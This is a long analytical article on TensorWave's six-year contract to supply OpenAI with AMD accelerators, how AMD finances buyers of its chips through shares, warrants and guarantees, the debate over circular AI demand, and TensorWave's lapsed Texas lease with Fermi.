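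Having one tenant should also make TensorWave's job easier in some ways. Several of the faults SemiAnalysis found in 2025 concerned user access and how jobs share a cluster, and OpenAI probably has its own software for much of that. But TensorWave still has to keep the power, cooling and network running, at a much larger scale than before.

Six years is a long time to keep an accelerator in service, because new chips are much faster. The peak 8-bit speed of AMD's best chip rose nearly eightfold in the 31 months between the MI300X and the MI455X, so the racks that TensorWave installs for OpenAI will probably be worth very little by 2033. If the price is fixed, OpenAI takes the risk of overpaying for old chips, since newer ones usually push rents down. TensorWave would be protected from that fall but would not earn more if a shortage pushed rents up.

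### If OpenAI's needs change

OpenAI might need less computing power than it expected, or prefer newer chips. Under a take-or-pay clause, it would have to keep paying anyway. Nexithon Technologies argues that TensorWave carries the risk that OpenAI's demand will change. That is true after the contract ends, and also during the contract if OpenAI can leave early. If it can't leave early, OpenAI carries most of the risk during the contract, as long as it can pay.

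OpenAI's Ohio lease shows that this last condition matters. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and run the campus, and Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Citing The Wall Street Journal, SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI scrapped the lease and nobody else wanted the site. According to the terms quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, OpenAI has to repay Nvidia whatever the guarantee costs it. The guarantee lasts at most 20 years and ends earlier if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease "in accordance with its terms".

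An owner would hardly need such a guarantee if it trusted OpenAI to pay for 20 years. The wording also implies that OpenAI has some right to leave the Ohio lease early, and OpenAI may have negotiated a similar right with TensorWave. TensorWave has not announced a guarantee for its own contract, and it is much less able than SoftBank to absorb a loss.

If OpenAI left, TensorWave would have to find someone else to rent more than 100,000 accelerators. Tatarchuk told theCUBE he doubted that even a hundred young labs could take computing power on the scale neoclouds were building. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic could use that many Helios racks, but they would know TensorWave was in trouble and could bargain for better terms. TensorWave could also divide the sites among smaller customers, but that would take longer and bring back the work of running a shared cluster.

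Leases may make the problem worse. The Texas lease had an initial term of 15 years, according to Foley & Lardner. If TensorWave has signed similar leases for OpenAI's sites, it will owe rent for about nine years after the contract ends and will need new chips and new tenants for those sites.

Once the sites are running, OpenAI will rent about 93% of TensorWave's capacity (457 of 492 megawatts), unless TensorWave also adds capacity for other customers. If TensorWave built and rented out a total of 2 gigawatts, OpenAI's share would fall to 23%, but TensorWave has announced no other customer of that size.

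Other companies have grown while depending this heavily on one buyer. Cerebras got 87% of its sales in the first half of 2024 from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It then signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion and went public in May 2026. However, Cerebras designs its own chips, so customers have few other places to get them. OpenAI can get the MI455X from several other clouds, which gives it more bargaining power with TensorWave when the six-year contract ends.

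## How AMD finances the buyers of its chips

TensorWave and all three customers it named in 2026 have ties to AMD. Such ties are common among chipmakers. In vendor financing, a supplier gives money or credit to the companies that buy its products, much as a car manufacturer lends drivers the price of a car. AMD buys shares in its customers, gives them rights to its own shares, guarantees their loans and backs their leases. The four methods differ mainly in when AMD has to pay and what it loses if a customer fails.

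### Buying shares in a customer

When AMD buys new shares in a young cloud company, the company gets cash that it can spend on AMD's chips and does not have to repay. AMD gains if the shares rise and loses its investment if the company fails. AMD Ventures has invested in TensorWave this way since 2024, most recently in the $350 million round.

AMD has a much larger deal with Anthropic. AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455Xs. AMD's second-quarter regulatory filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), seems to include this deal without naming Anthropic. It lists investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion, which AMD made after 27 June and expects to pay by the end of its 2028 fiscal year. The commitments are "subject to certain contingencies", which AMD does not describe. If one of them is that Anthropic installs the chips, AMD can withhold money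 when orders fall short.

Meta may buy up to $60 billion of AMD's chips over five years, according to a Reuters figure cited in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026). If that covers all 6 gigawatts of Meta's agreement, AMD's chips cost about $10 billion a gigawatt, and Anthropic would need about $20 billion for its 2 gigawatts. AMD's investment of up to $5 billion would then cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's purchase.

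Dina reported in October 2026, in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start*, that AMD is also putting $1 billion into a share offering by Meta. That is less than 2% of what Meta may spend on AMD's chips, so it can't explain Meta's decision to buy them. AMD's other arrangement with Meta is far more valuable.

### Paying customers in AMD's own shares

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and in February 2026 it gave Meta another on the same scale. OpenAI has until October 2030 to use its warrant, and Meta has until February 2031. The process has five steps:

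1. AMD issues the warrant. No money changes hands.
2. The customer's purchases of Instinct accelerators reach a set milestone.
3. AMD's share price reaches a set target. For the last block of Meta's shares, the target is $600.
4. The customer meets some further technical and commercial conditions.
5. The customer pays a cent per share for that block and can keep the shares or sell them.

No shares had reached the final step by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). At the early November price of about $484, all 320 million shares would be worth roughly $155 billion. OpenAI and Meta would pay $3.2 million for them and own about 16% of AMD.

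Meta's warrant would be worth $77 billion, more than the $60 billion it may spend on the chips. AMD did not intend the warrant to be worth more than the chips. It bought back shares in the first quarter of 2026 for about $200 each, and at that price Meta's warrant would have been worth at most $32 billion. The share price has since more than doubled. Even $32 billion is about half the price of the chips, and a customer with that much to gain might well choose a chip it would otherwise have rejected.

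The deals leave AMD's existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, though they may still gain overall because the deals probably helped to raise the share price. The cost of the warrants has started to appear in AMD's accounts, with a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AMD has to revalue the warrants every quarter, and Colliander explains that the charge grows when AMD's shares rise. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expects the revaluations to increase.

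Under the warrants, purchases count towards the milestones even if OpenAI makes them "indirectly through authorized third-parties". TensorWave is buying MI455Xs to serve OpenAI, so it is very likely one of these third parties. If so, OpenAI earns AMD shares for chips that TensorWave pays for. If OpenAI earned shares in proportion to power, TensorWave's 7.6% of the planned 6 gigawatts would bring it about 12 million shares, worth $5.9 billion at November's price. Every dollar of hourly rent per accelerator adds about $7 billion to the value of TensorWave's contract, so the shares could offset a large part of what OpenAI pays. This is only a rough guide, because the real milestones come in steps and depend on the share price.

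### Guaranteeing a loan

A neocloud usually buys its machines mostly with borrowed money. Lenders charge young companies high rates because the companies may fail and the chips that secure the loans lose value quickly. If AMD guarantees a loan, the lender can rely on AMD for repayment instead.

The known case is Crusoe, the neocloud for which AMD was reportedly set to guarantee a $300 million loan. The reported interest rate was about 6%. The arrangement works like this:

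1. Crusoe borrows the money and buys AMD's accelerators.
2. It rents them to customers and repays the lender from the rent.
3. If it can't find enough customers, AMD rents the idle chips itself.
4. AMD's rent then goes towards repaying the loan.

Suppose Crusoe would have paid 10% without AMD's support, a hypothetical rate. If it repaid the loan in five equal annual payments, each would be about $79 million at 10% and $71 million at 6%. The savings would be worth about $33 million at the time of the loan, or 11% of the amount borrowed. For Crusoe, the guarantee is therefore much like an 11% discount on the chips. But unlike a discount, which would cost AMD money on every sale, the guarantee costs it money only if the chips sit idle.

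Some of the saving is real, and the rest comes from moving risk from the lender to AMD. The chips are worth more to AMD than to a bank, which would struggle to use thousands of repossessed accelerators. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's own programmers are short of machines, and AMD knows who else wants to rent the chips. That advantage would shrink in a general slump, when many neoclouds would have idle chips at the same time. AMD would owe rent on far more chips than its programmers could use, and its sales of new chips would be falling too.

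### Backing a lease

Data-centre owners, like lenders, worry that a neocloud won't pay them. An owner typically borrows to build, and its bank wants to know that a tenant will pay the rent for ten or fifteen years. A neocloud founded in 2023 can't offer much assurance. With lease support, AMD promises to pay the rent if the neocloud doesn't, so the owner gets its construction loan and the neocloud gets a building in which to install AMD's chips.

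AMD has given this kind of support for 152 megawatts that neoclouds are leasing from Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that now rents out data-centre space. The neoclouds' names are not public. AMD also agreed to support TensorWave's lease with the developer Fermi in Texas, but that lease has since ended.

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists $4.1 billion as the most the company could have to pay under its lease guarantees as of 28 March. The maximum was still $4.1 billion on 27 June. It should fall as tenants pay their rent, so either few of the leases had started by then or new guarantees offset the decline.

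AMD says that under its guarantees, it typically has to pay if the tenant defaults. In exchange, it may receive warrants, which give it the right to buy shares in the neocloud.

The $4.1 billion is AMD's maximum loss, and its likely loss is much smaller. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of it were rent due in equal amounts over 15 years, or $273 million a year. If every tenant failed after five years, $2.7 billion would still be due. If AMD then found new tenants at 70% of the old rent, it would have to cover the other 30%, about $820 million. AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford that loss.

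However, the $4.1 billion covers only guarantees of leases, so it would not include a guarantee of a loan like Crusoe's. It also excludes the leases that AMD signs as a tenant, which have grown quickly. At the end of June AMD had signed leases worth $4.5 billion, mostly or entirely for data centres, that had not yet started. It then signed another $9.5 billion of data-centre leases, which run for up to 16 years and begin in 2027 and 2028. AMD does not explain what it wants the space for. It needs some for its own programmers, but $14 billion of leases is a lot for a company that designs chips but does not manufacture them. If AMD intends to sublet the space to customers, it takes more risk than a guarantor, because it owes the rent from the first day whether or not a customer moves in.

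### Does AMD rent machines back from TensorWave?

AMD rents computing power from cloud companies. In its second-quarter filing, it disclosed multi-year commitments to pay for "cloud compute capacity", which it expects to use itself or pass on to others. AMD owes less if the cloud company sells the capacity to someone else, which is also how a promise to rent idle chips would work.

The filing combines cloud capacity commitments with those for wafers, components, software and licences, so the amount for cloud capacity alone is unknown. Payments due after 2026 rose from $7.3 billion in March to $12.9 billion in June. Wafer and component orders usually fall due fairly soon, so long-term cloud contracts may account for much of the increase.

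AMD does not name the cloud companies, and it is unclear whether TensorWave is one of them. It would be a natural choice because it uses only AMD's chips and two of its founders used to run a cloud that AMD used for internal testing. If TensorWave is one of them, AMD's rent would count as revenue for TensorWave even if outside customers did not want the service. This would be less of a concern if AMD's programmers were using the machines, since AMD would then have to rent them somewhere.

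### Following one dollar

An invented dollar shows how an investment can come back to AMD as a sale.

1. AMD buys $1 of new shares in TensorWave. It has exchanged cash for shares, so its accounts show no expense.
2. TensorWave spends the dollar on a cluster. In The Next Platform's estimate for the 2025 cluster, accelerators made up about 66% of the cost, so 66 cents go to AMD and 34 cents go to the makers of servers and network equipment.
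3. AMD records 66 cents of revenue. Across all its products, it kept 54% of revenue after production costs in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate the chips cost 30 cents to make, which leaves a gross profit of 36 cents.
4. AMD now has 64 cents less cash than it started with (−100 + 66 − 30) and owns shares for which it paid $1.

AMD reports the sale and the profit on its income statement, but not the dollar it invested in TensorWave to fund the purchase. If TensorWave succeeds, this is harmless, and AMD has made a good investment as well as a sale. If the shares become worthless, AMD has to write off the dollar, and its 36-cent profit becomes a 64-cent loss.

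Without borrowing, AMD's investment in TensorWave only funds part of AMD's own sale, which is a poor way to make money. AMD gets much more revenue for each dollar it invests when TensorWave also borrows. If lenders provide $3 for every $1 of shareholders' money, AMD's dollar supports a $4 cluster, and $2.63 of that goes to AMD for chips. Most of the money then comes from lenders, who have no stake in chip sales and want to know how TensorWave will repay them.

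Outsiders have to provide nearly all the money for TensorWave's largest project. At $10 billion a gigawatt, the chips for OpenAI's 457 megawatts would cost about $4.6 billion. The whole June round, including the money from Magnetar and the other investors, would cover less than 8% of that.

### When the final user pays

Lenders depend on what users pay for the machines. In a hypothetical example, a cluster costs $100 million. AMD buys $10 million of shares, other shareholders invest $15 million, and lenders provide $75 million with a guarantee from AMD. Interest over the life of the loan is $20 million, so TensorWave owes lenders a total of $95 million. AMD sells TensorWave $66 million of chips and makes a gross profit of $36 million. The table shows the results at two levels of demand, measured by what users pay over the life of the cluster minus power, staff and other running costs.

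| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Users pay | $130 million | $80 million |
| Lenders receive from TensorWave | $95 million | $80 million |
| AMD pays under its guarantee | nothing | $15 million |
| Left for all shareholders | $35 million | nothing |
| AMD's gain or loss on its shares | $4 million gain | $10 million loss |
| AMD's gross profit on the chips | $36 million | $36 million |
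| AMD's overall result | $40 million gain | $11 million gain |

If demand is strong, users' payments cover all the cluster's costs, and AMD's role in financing it makes no difference to anyone else. If AMD had stayed out, an investor more willing to take the risk would have made the same money.

If demand is weak, the other shareholders lose all their money, but AMD still comes out $11 million ahead because of its profit on the chips. In this example, AMD loses money only if users pay less than $69 million to use a cluster that cost $100 million. The example leaves out AMD's research and overhead costs, and AMD's margin on accelerators may be lower than on its other products. But it shows why a supplier with high margins may want to finance customers that a bank would turn down, and why AMD's willingness to invest is weak evidence that a project will be profitable.

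The source of the chip user's money also matters. Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising income. OpenAI has real customers too, but it spends more than it earns and depends on investors for the rest. Some of its money may eventually come from AMD itself, if OpenAI sells the AMD shares it earns. OpenAI's contract makes TensorWave much less dependent on AMD's support, but customers will not fully fund the chips until revenue from ChatGPT's users and others covers OpenAI's costs.

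### The charge of circular demand

Critics say deals like these show how circular the AI boom has become, with the same companies acting as one another's customers, suppliers and investors. The full argument against AMD has five premises.

1. AMD gives money, shares or credit to companies that buy its chips.
2. Some of them would buy fewer chips, or none, without it.
3. AMD's sales therefore exaggerate what customers want.
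4. Investors take the sales as a sign of strong demand. They bid up the shares of AMD and its customers, which makes the next deal easier to finance.
5. Because the same few companies are involved on every side, trouble at one of them would hurt all the others at once.

AMD's filings establish the first premise. Some evidence also supports the claim that rising share prices feed back into new deals. A warrant on AMD's shares is worth more to its recipient as the share price rises. AMD's investments can also add to its reported profits, because it revalues its stakes in private companies when it observes a new price, for instance in a funding round. AMD Ventures co-led the TensorWave round that set such a price. But the effect was small. At the end of June, AMD's accumulated gains on all its private holdings were $118 million, compared with net income of $2.3 billion for the quarter.

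In late November 2026 the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported, and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to reach others. The Bank was concerned with the whole industry, including the giant cloud companies' bonds. Its warning does not show that anyone's demand for chips is false, since financial ties between companies can be dangerous even if every customer is genuine.

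The usual precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and data network equipment, lent money to new carriers, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. Sales grew fast and looked like evidence of strong demand, but many carriers never found enough paying customers. Winstar, which Lucent had financed, went bankrupt in April 2001. When carriers failed, the manufacturers lost both the money they had lent and future orders.

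AMD's position is safer in one respect, because its largest incentives are warrants, which would become cheap or never take effect if its shares collapsed. A bad loan, by contrast, costs the lender most in a slump. Demand also looks stronger today. Cloud companies report that customers are waiting for accelerators, whereas carriers laid a great deal of fibre that went unused for years. But fibre stays useful for decades, and later owners made good use of it. Accelerators lose most of their value within several years, so a lender or guarantor who took them over in a slump would recover much less.

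### How much of its demand has AMD paid for?

The weakest part of the charge is the claim that customers would not otherwise have bought the chips. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters in a remark Colliander quotes that the incentives contributed to some of AMD's sales, but that unmet demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the bigger factor. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Meta would have done without a warrant, so the best available check is to compare AMD's support with its sales.

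In the first half of 2026, AMD spent $844 million on long-term investments of all kinds, and its data-centre business had revenue of $12.5 billion. If the recipients had spent all of that money on orders from AMD, those orders would have made up less than 7% of the revenue. If each dollar had also attracted $3 in loans, as in the example above, the share would be about 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because AMD also invests in companies that buy few accelerators or none. But the calculation leaves out guarantees, and data-centre revenue includes AMD's ordinary server processors, so the share of accelerator sales could be higher.

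The warrants had little to do with those sales, because the purchases that count towards them had barely begun. AMD first recorded a charge for the warrants in the third quarter, when data-centre revenue reached $8.5 billion and the first Helios racks went to customers. Circular demand therefore explains little of AMD's growth up to mid-2026. It could explain much more from 2027, when AMD expects three companies that have been offered its money or shares, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, to install chips in large numbers.

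Defenders of these deals can also point out that AMD is a small player in this kind of finance. Nvidia does the same on a far larger scale:

| | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in AI companies | up to $5 billion in new commitments in mid-2026 | more than $40 billion in 2026 |
| Meta's share offering | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Guarantees | $4.1 billion for all leases in June | up to $105 billion for one campus in Ohio |

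Nvidia's Ohio guarantee works much like AMD's. Under the terms quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and then gradually shrinks. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet, which also designs AI chips, had guaranteed $48.0 billion of other companies' data-centre leases by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion in December 2025. Warrants are also becoming more common. Cerebras has given them to OpenAI, and the chipmaker Marvell has given Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

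AMD is not unusual in financing its customers, but the Bank of England's concern still stands, because a practice that is risky at one company is a larger risk when the whole industry adopts it. The Federal Reserve has raised a similar concern. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies have made $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Cape Fear Advisors found from the companies' filings that guarantees for other firms make up only about 4% of the total. Most of the rest is the companies' own leases and orders. On that evidence, the industry's largest exposure is to its own forecasts of demand, and its exposure through support for customers is much smaller.

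Sirois (2026), in *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens*, thinks AMD's and Nvidia's approaches are dangerous in very different ways. Nvidia has promised much more cash, which it would have to find even in a slump. AMD has promised up to 16% of the company, and its shareholders give up the most if everything goes well. AMD's offer to OpenAI and Meta is extraordinarily generous relative to the chips it sells. That fits the doubters' view that AMD still has to pay large customers to choose it over Nvidia, though it may have to pay them only once, because a customer that has spent billions on AMD's racks and rewritten its software for them has much less reason to leave when the warrants run out.

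## How much capacity TensorWave runs, and the Texas lease that ended

TensorWave needs buildings with enough power to run its chips. In November 2026 it had 35 megawatts installed and said it had secured more than 2 gigawatts, more than 57 times as much. Both figures can be true because companies in this industry quote megawatts at every stage, from undeveloped land to running servers.

### From a field to a paying customer

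A typical data-centre project has six stages, and it can fail at any of them.

1. **An option on land.** A developer pays a landowner a fairly small sum for the right to buy or lease a site within a set time. If the developer can't get power, water or permits, it lets the option lapse.
2. **A signed lease.** The tenant often begins with a letter of intent, which usually binds neither side, and then signs a lease. Even a binding lease may not take effect until the parties meet certain conditions, such as finding someone to guarantee the rent. Lawyers call that moment the closing.
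3. **A grid connection.** The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. This can take years, and the utility may offer less power than the developer wanted. Some developers plan their own power plants instead, and then they depend on deliveries of turbines and fuel.
4. **A finished building.** The developer borrows most of the cost, usually on the strength of the lease. Lenders may refuse, and transformers or cooling equipment may arrive late.
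5. **Installed chips.** The tenant buys the accelerators, connects them and tests them. If the chips are late or the tenant runs short of money, it may owe rent on an empty hall.
6. **Paying use.** Customers have to want the machines at a price that covers their cost. An unreliable cluster can be fully powered and earn very little.

The sequence varies, and a developer may order turbines before it has a tenant. TensorWave normally joins as a tenant at the second stage, so it depends on its landlords for the grid connection and the building. Nexithon Technologies says grid connections "have been slipping across the industry".

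A company can call its megawatts contracted from the second stage, or from the first if it holds the option itself. They don't become operating capacity until the fifth stage or bring in money until the sixth.

### Two ways to count a megawatt

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power divided by its IT load. A ratio of 1.25 means cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to what the computers draw. Efficient new sites come close to 1.1, and older ones can exceed 1.5.

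This ratio matters for the Texas site that TensorWave leased from the developer Fermi. Foley & Lardner, TensorWave's law firm for the lease, described it as having 222 megawatts of "total facility power". At a ratio of 1.25, the computers would get

222 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 178 megawatts.

ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026) gave the 222 megawatts as IT capacity instead. The law firm is the better source because it worked on the contract. The 44-megawatt difference is more than TensorWave's installed capacity in November.

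Measured on the same basis, the Texas site was about 39% as big as the OpenAI contract. Dividing the site's 222 megawatts by the contract's 457 gives 49%, which is too high because the OpenAI figure is IT capacity, as 每经网 reported, and the Texas figure is not.

### Two gigawatts or 500 megawatts?

The published figures for TensorWave's capacity measure several different things.

| Date | Figure | Origin | What it seems to count |
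|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | more than 2 gigawatts | TensorWave's funding announcement | long-term capacity it had "secured" |
| June 2026 | 500 megawatts | Horton's interview with the Journal, via SiliconANGLE | signed leases, mostly for sites not yet online |
| June 2026 | 2 gigawatts | the same interview | Horton's goal for the next year |
| June 2026 | 3 sites, each with 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts | the same interview | running machines |
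| 2025 | 8,192 MI325Xs | The Next Platform | one cluster |
| November 2026 | 35 megawatts | Nexithon Technologies | installed capacity |

TensorWave announced in June that it had already secured 2 gigawatts, but in an interview published the same day, Horton described 2 gigawatts as a target. Growth can't explain the difference, since both came out on the same day. The most likely explanation is that the announcement counted rights to future space as well as signed leases. TensorWave's deals often include such rights. Leodex's *TensorWave raises $100M Series A led by AMD Ventures*, a weak source, describes an agreement with the data-centre company TECfusions that starts with 10 to 20 megawatts and aims for 1 gigawatt. The Texas lease, which TensorWave signed two months after the announcement, also included the right to expand, from 222 megawatts to more than 650.

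A few agreements like these could easily add up to 2 gigawatts even if the signed leases covered only 500 megawatts. If so, the two June figures are compatible, and Horton's goal was to turn the rights into leases. This is an inference, because TensorWave has not published a breakdown. The 500-megawatt figure is the better guide to what landlords were preparing for the company.

In November, just after losing the Texas site, TensorWave again said it had more than 2 gigawatts, according to Dina. It may never have counted Texas, since it was already using the figure before it signed that lease. Even so, the total didn't visibly change when TensorWave leased and then lost a site with room for 650 megawatts, so it is a poor measure of progress.

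TensorWave's leases totaled 500 megawatts, including 42 at its three running sites. The remaining 458 megawatts almost exactly matched the size of the OpenAI contract. That is probably a coincidence, because 500 is a round number and may refer to total facility power. If it does, the leases would support only about 400 megawatts of IT load, including the existing sites, and TensorWave would have needed to lease roughly 90 more megawatts of IT load to supply OpenAI and keep its other customers.

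### How much is running

The three sites are in Arizona, Florida and Pennsylvania. Together they had about 42 megawatts in June, but five months later Nexithon Technologies put TensorWave's installed capacity at 35 megawatts. A drop would be surprising, since TensorWave was adding MI355Xs during those months. Rounding can't explain the difference either, because 35 megawatts averages 11.7 per site, compared with about 14 in June.

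The two figures are consistent if the first is total facility power and the second is IT load. The ratio would be 42 ÷ 35 = 1.2, which is normal for a data centre. The June figure may instead have included space where TensorWave had not yet installed machines. Either way, a reasonable estimate of TensorWave's operating capacity is around 35 to 40 megawatts.

The figure of 30,000 accelerators is harder to confirm. A 14-megawatt site could plausibly hold 10,000 MI325Xs. AMD gives the chip a maximum power of 1,000 watts, so they would use up to 10 megawatts and leave 4 for everything else. Ten thousand MI355Xs, at 1,400 watts each, could use all 14 megawatts. The June figures therefore seem to be for sites filled mainly with older chips.

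The cluster of 8,192 MI325Xs is only part of the total. If it is in Tucson, as the analysts who used it say, it could make up most of the 10,000 accelerators at the Arizona site. In June 2025, while still building it, TensorWave called it the largest AMD-specific training cluster in North America. The company has not advertised anything comparable in Florida or Pennsylvania, which is a little odd if each has 10,000 accelerators too. Those sites may run many smaller clusters, but identical figures for sites in three states look more like an average, or the number each site was designed for, than a count of installed chips.

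### The lease in Texas

Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas and US energy secretary, founded Fermi in 2025 with Toby Neugebauer, its first chief executive. The company leased more than 5,000 acres near Amarillo, in the Texas Panhandle, for a campus called Project Matador. It planned to build power plants there with a total capacity of 17 gigawatts to supply data centres on the site directly. ServerNews lists gas, solar, wind and nuclear power among the intended sources.

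Fermi struggled to find tenants. In September 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent with a company rated investment grade, meaning that rating agencies thought it unlikely to default. In November the company agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction. The company ended that agreement on 11 December, before Fermi drew any of the money, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back*. The two sides kept negotiating a lease, but the prospective tenant eventually dropped out. Bloomberg Government's *Panhandle Nuclear AI Project Stalls, CEO Fired* (2026) reported in May that Fermi's board had dismissed Neugebauer after months of talks produced no client.

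TensorWave was therefore an important customer for Fermi. When Fermi (2026) published its second-quarter results on 13 August, its chairman, Marius Haas, announced a binding agreement with "our first anchor customer". TensorWave would lease a turnkey data centre, meaning that Fermi would hand it over ready for TensorWave's machines, in phases from the second half of 2027. The initial term was 15 years, and Foley & Lardner put Fermi's expected revenue at about $6.5 billion.

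That averages $433 million a year, more than the $350 million TensorWave had raised in June. The total was over four times the company's valuation. TensorWave could pay only if customers rented the machines it installed there.

The lease was binding but had not closed. On 22 September, Fermi (2026) announced that the parties had moved the closing date to 31 October while "guaranty discussions" continued. Fermi presented the extension as a sign of both companies' commitment, but more than a month after it had announced its anchor customer, the parties still had not settled who would guarantee the deal.

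About three weeks later, AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first phase, and a second agreement set terms for expanding the site to 650 megawatts. Fermi's shares rose 14.46%, according to Holloway (2026) in *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*. Even so, ServerNews gave a closing price of $3.16 on 14 October, down from $25 the year before.

ServerNews interpreted the deal as AMD guaranteeing Fermi's obligations. AMD was more likely guaranteeing TensorWave's rent, because its other lease guarantees cover the tenant's rent. If AMD had guaranteed Fermi's obligations, it could have lost money if Fermi failed, even if TensorWave was financially healthy.

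Guaranteeing all the rent would have been a large commitment even for AMD. It would have added $6.5 billion to AMD's maximum exposure on lease guarantees, which stood at $4.1 billion in June. In return, AMD could expect to sell roughly $1.8 billion of chips, based on about 178 megawatts of IT load and the $10 billion a gigawatt that Meta seems to be paying. TensorWave would probably have bought replacement chips at least once in 15 years, but AMD still had good reason to guarantee only part of the rent.

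The lease ended in early November, soon after the new closing date. Nexithon Technologies wrote that the two sides had "separated", which doesn't make clear who ended the lease or why. Fermi turned to a larger prospective tenant, reportedly Amazon. But *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on 5 December the only tenant document for the campus was a non-binding letter of intent. Such a letter commits a tenant to much less than TensorWave's lease did, though Amazon could pay the rent far more easily than TensorWave could.

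### Would a stronger tenant have kept the site?

The guarantee talks are good evidence that TensorWave's own promise to pay was not enough for Fermi, even though Fermi had strong reason to be flexible because it had no other client and badly needed one. A landlord with several tenants competing for its space could ask for more.

Loans to CoreWeave, a much bigger neocloud, fit this pattern, since lenders evidently trust its contract with Meta more than they trust CoreWeave itself. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave pays an effective 7% on a loan secured by the equipment that serves Meta, which gives lenders only a limited claim on CoreWeave, and 9% to 15% on loans that it guarantees. Some of the difference is due to age, because the 15% loan dates from 2023, when lending against accelerators was new. But even the recent loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost 9% to 11%.

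Fermi's finances probably made a guarantee more necessary. It pays 12.3% to 16.9% interest on its turbine and equipment loans, and a developer borrowing at those rates can't easily persuade a bank to accept an unproven tenant as well. A richer landlord might have leased to TensorWave without AMD's help, or asked for a large deposit instead.

The lease ended even though AMD had announced its support more than two weeks before the closing date, so it would be wrong to conclude that weak credit ended it. Fermi's first prospective tenant also withdrew, despite having an investment-grade rating. A company with good credit has more sites to choose from and can more easily walk away from a project it doubts.

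Losing the site may also have harmed TensorWave less than it seemed. Fermi still had to build power plants and a data centre while paying very high interest, and a tenant that had ordered chips for late 2027 could have had nowhere to put them. TensorWave announced the OpenAI contract, with its delivery dates, after the lease ended, so those dates presumably don't depend on the Texas site.

### From 35 megawatts to more than 450

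The sites TensorWave is known to have are small.

| Site | Landlord | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | TECfusions, for at least part | about 14 megawatts | running |
| Pennsylvania | TECfusions, for at least part | about 14 megawatts | running |
| Florida | unnamed | about 14 megawatts | running |
| Several US sites for OpenAI | unnamed | 457 megawatts of IT load | due by early 2028 |
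| Carson County, Texas | Fermi | 222 megawatts of total power | lease ended |

Nexithon Technologies reports that TensorWave signed an agreement with TECfusions in January for 20 megawatts in Pennsylvania and Arizona. This may overlap with the 28 megawatts already in those states in June. Even if all of it is new, the named sites total about 62 megawatts. The 20 megawatts are only 2% of the gigawatt that the two companies were reportedly aiming for, so TECfusions would have to provide far more space to house much of OpenAI's capacity.

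TensorWave has to add roughly 30 megawatts a month to grow from 35 megawatts to more than 450 in about 14 months. In its first three years it added about one megawatt a month. It would have to install about 1,865 Helios racks, an average of more than four a day over the 14 months. The actual pace would have to be faster because the first site won't open until some time in the first half of 2027.

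The increase is smaller in chips than in power, because each MI455X uses much more power than the older models. The contract covers roughly 134,000 accelerators, about four and a half times the 30,000 that TensorWave reportedly had in June. The racks also arrive largely assembled, and there are 1,865 of them, about half the number of eight-chip servers that 30,000 accelerators would fill. But each rack needs liquid cooling and around 245 kilowatts, and TensorWave has never run Helios at this scale.

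The power and the buildings are likely to take longest. Fermi said it already had land, permits, water and power equipment for Project Matador, but in August 2026 it did not expect to deliver any of TensorWave's space until the second half of 2027, about a year later. If OpenAI's sites take as long, work on the first of them must have been well under way by the middle of 2026. That is plausible, given Horton's 500 megawatts of signed leases. A site that still had no secure power supply in November 2026 would be unlikely to open by early 2028.

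## What the expansion costs and who bears the losses

The Texas lease that ended in November would have cost TensorWave an average of $433 million a year, so the $350 million round would have covered less than ten months' rent. That is $1.95 million a year for each megawatt of total power, or about $2.4 million for each megawatt that reaches the computers. If the landlords of OpenAI's sites charge similar rents, TensorWave will pay roughly $1.1 billion a year for 457 megawatts, which covers only the space.

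### What 457 megawatts cost to equip

Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments*, put the total for a 10-gigawatt campus at more than $500 billion, or about $50 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, 457 megawatts would cost $22.9 billion, and the June round would cover 1.5% of that.

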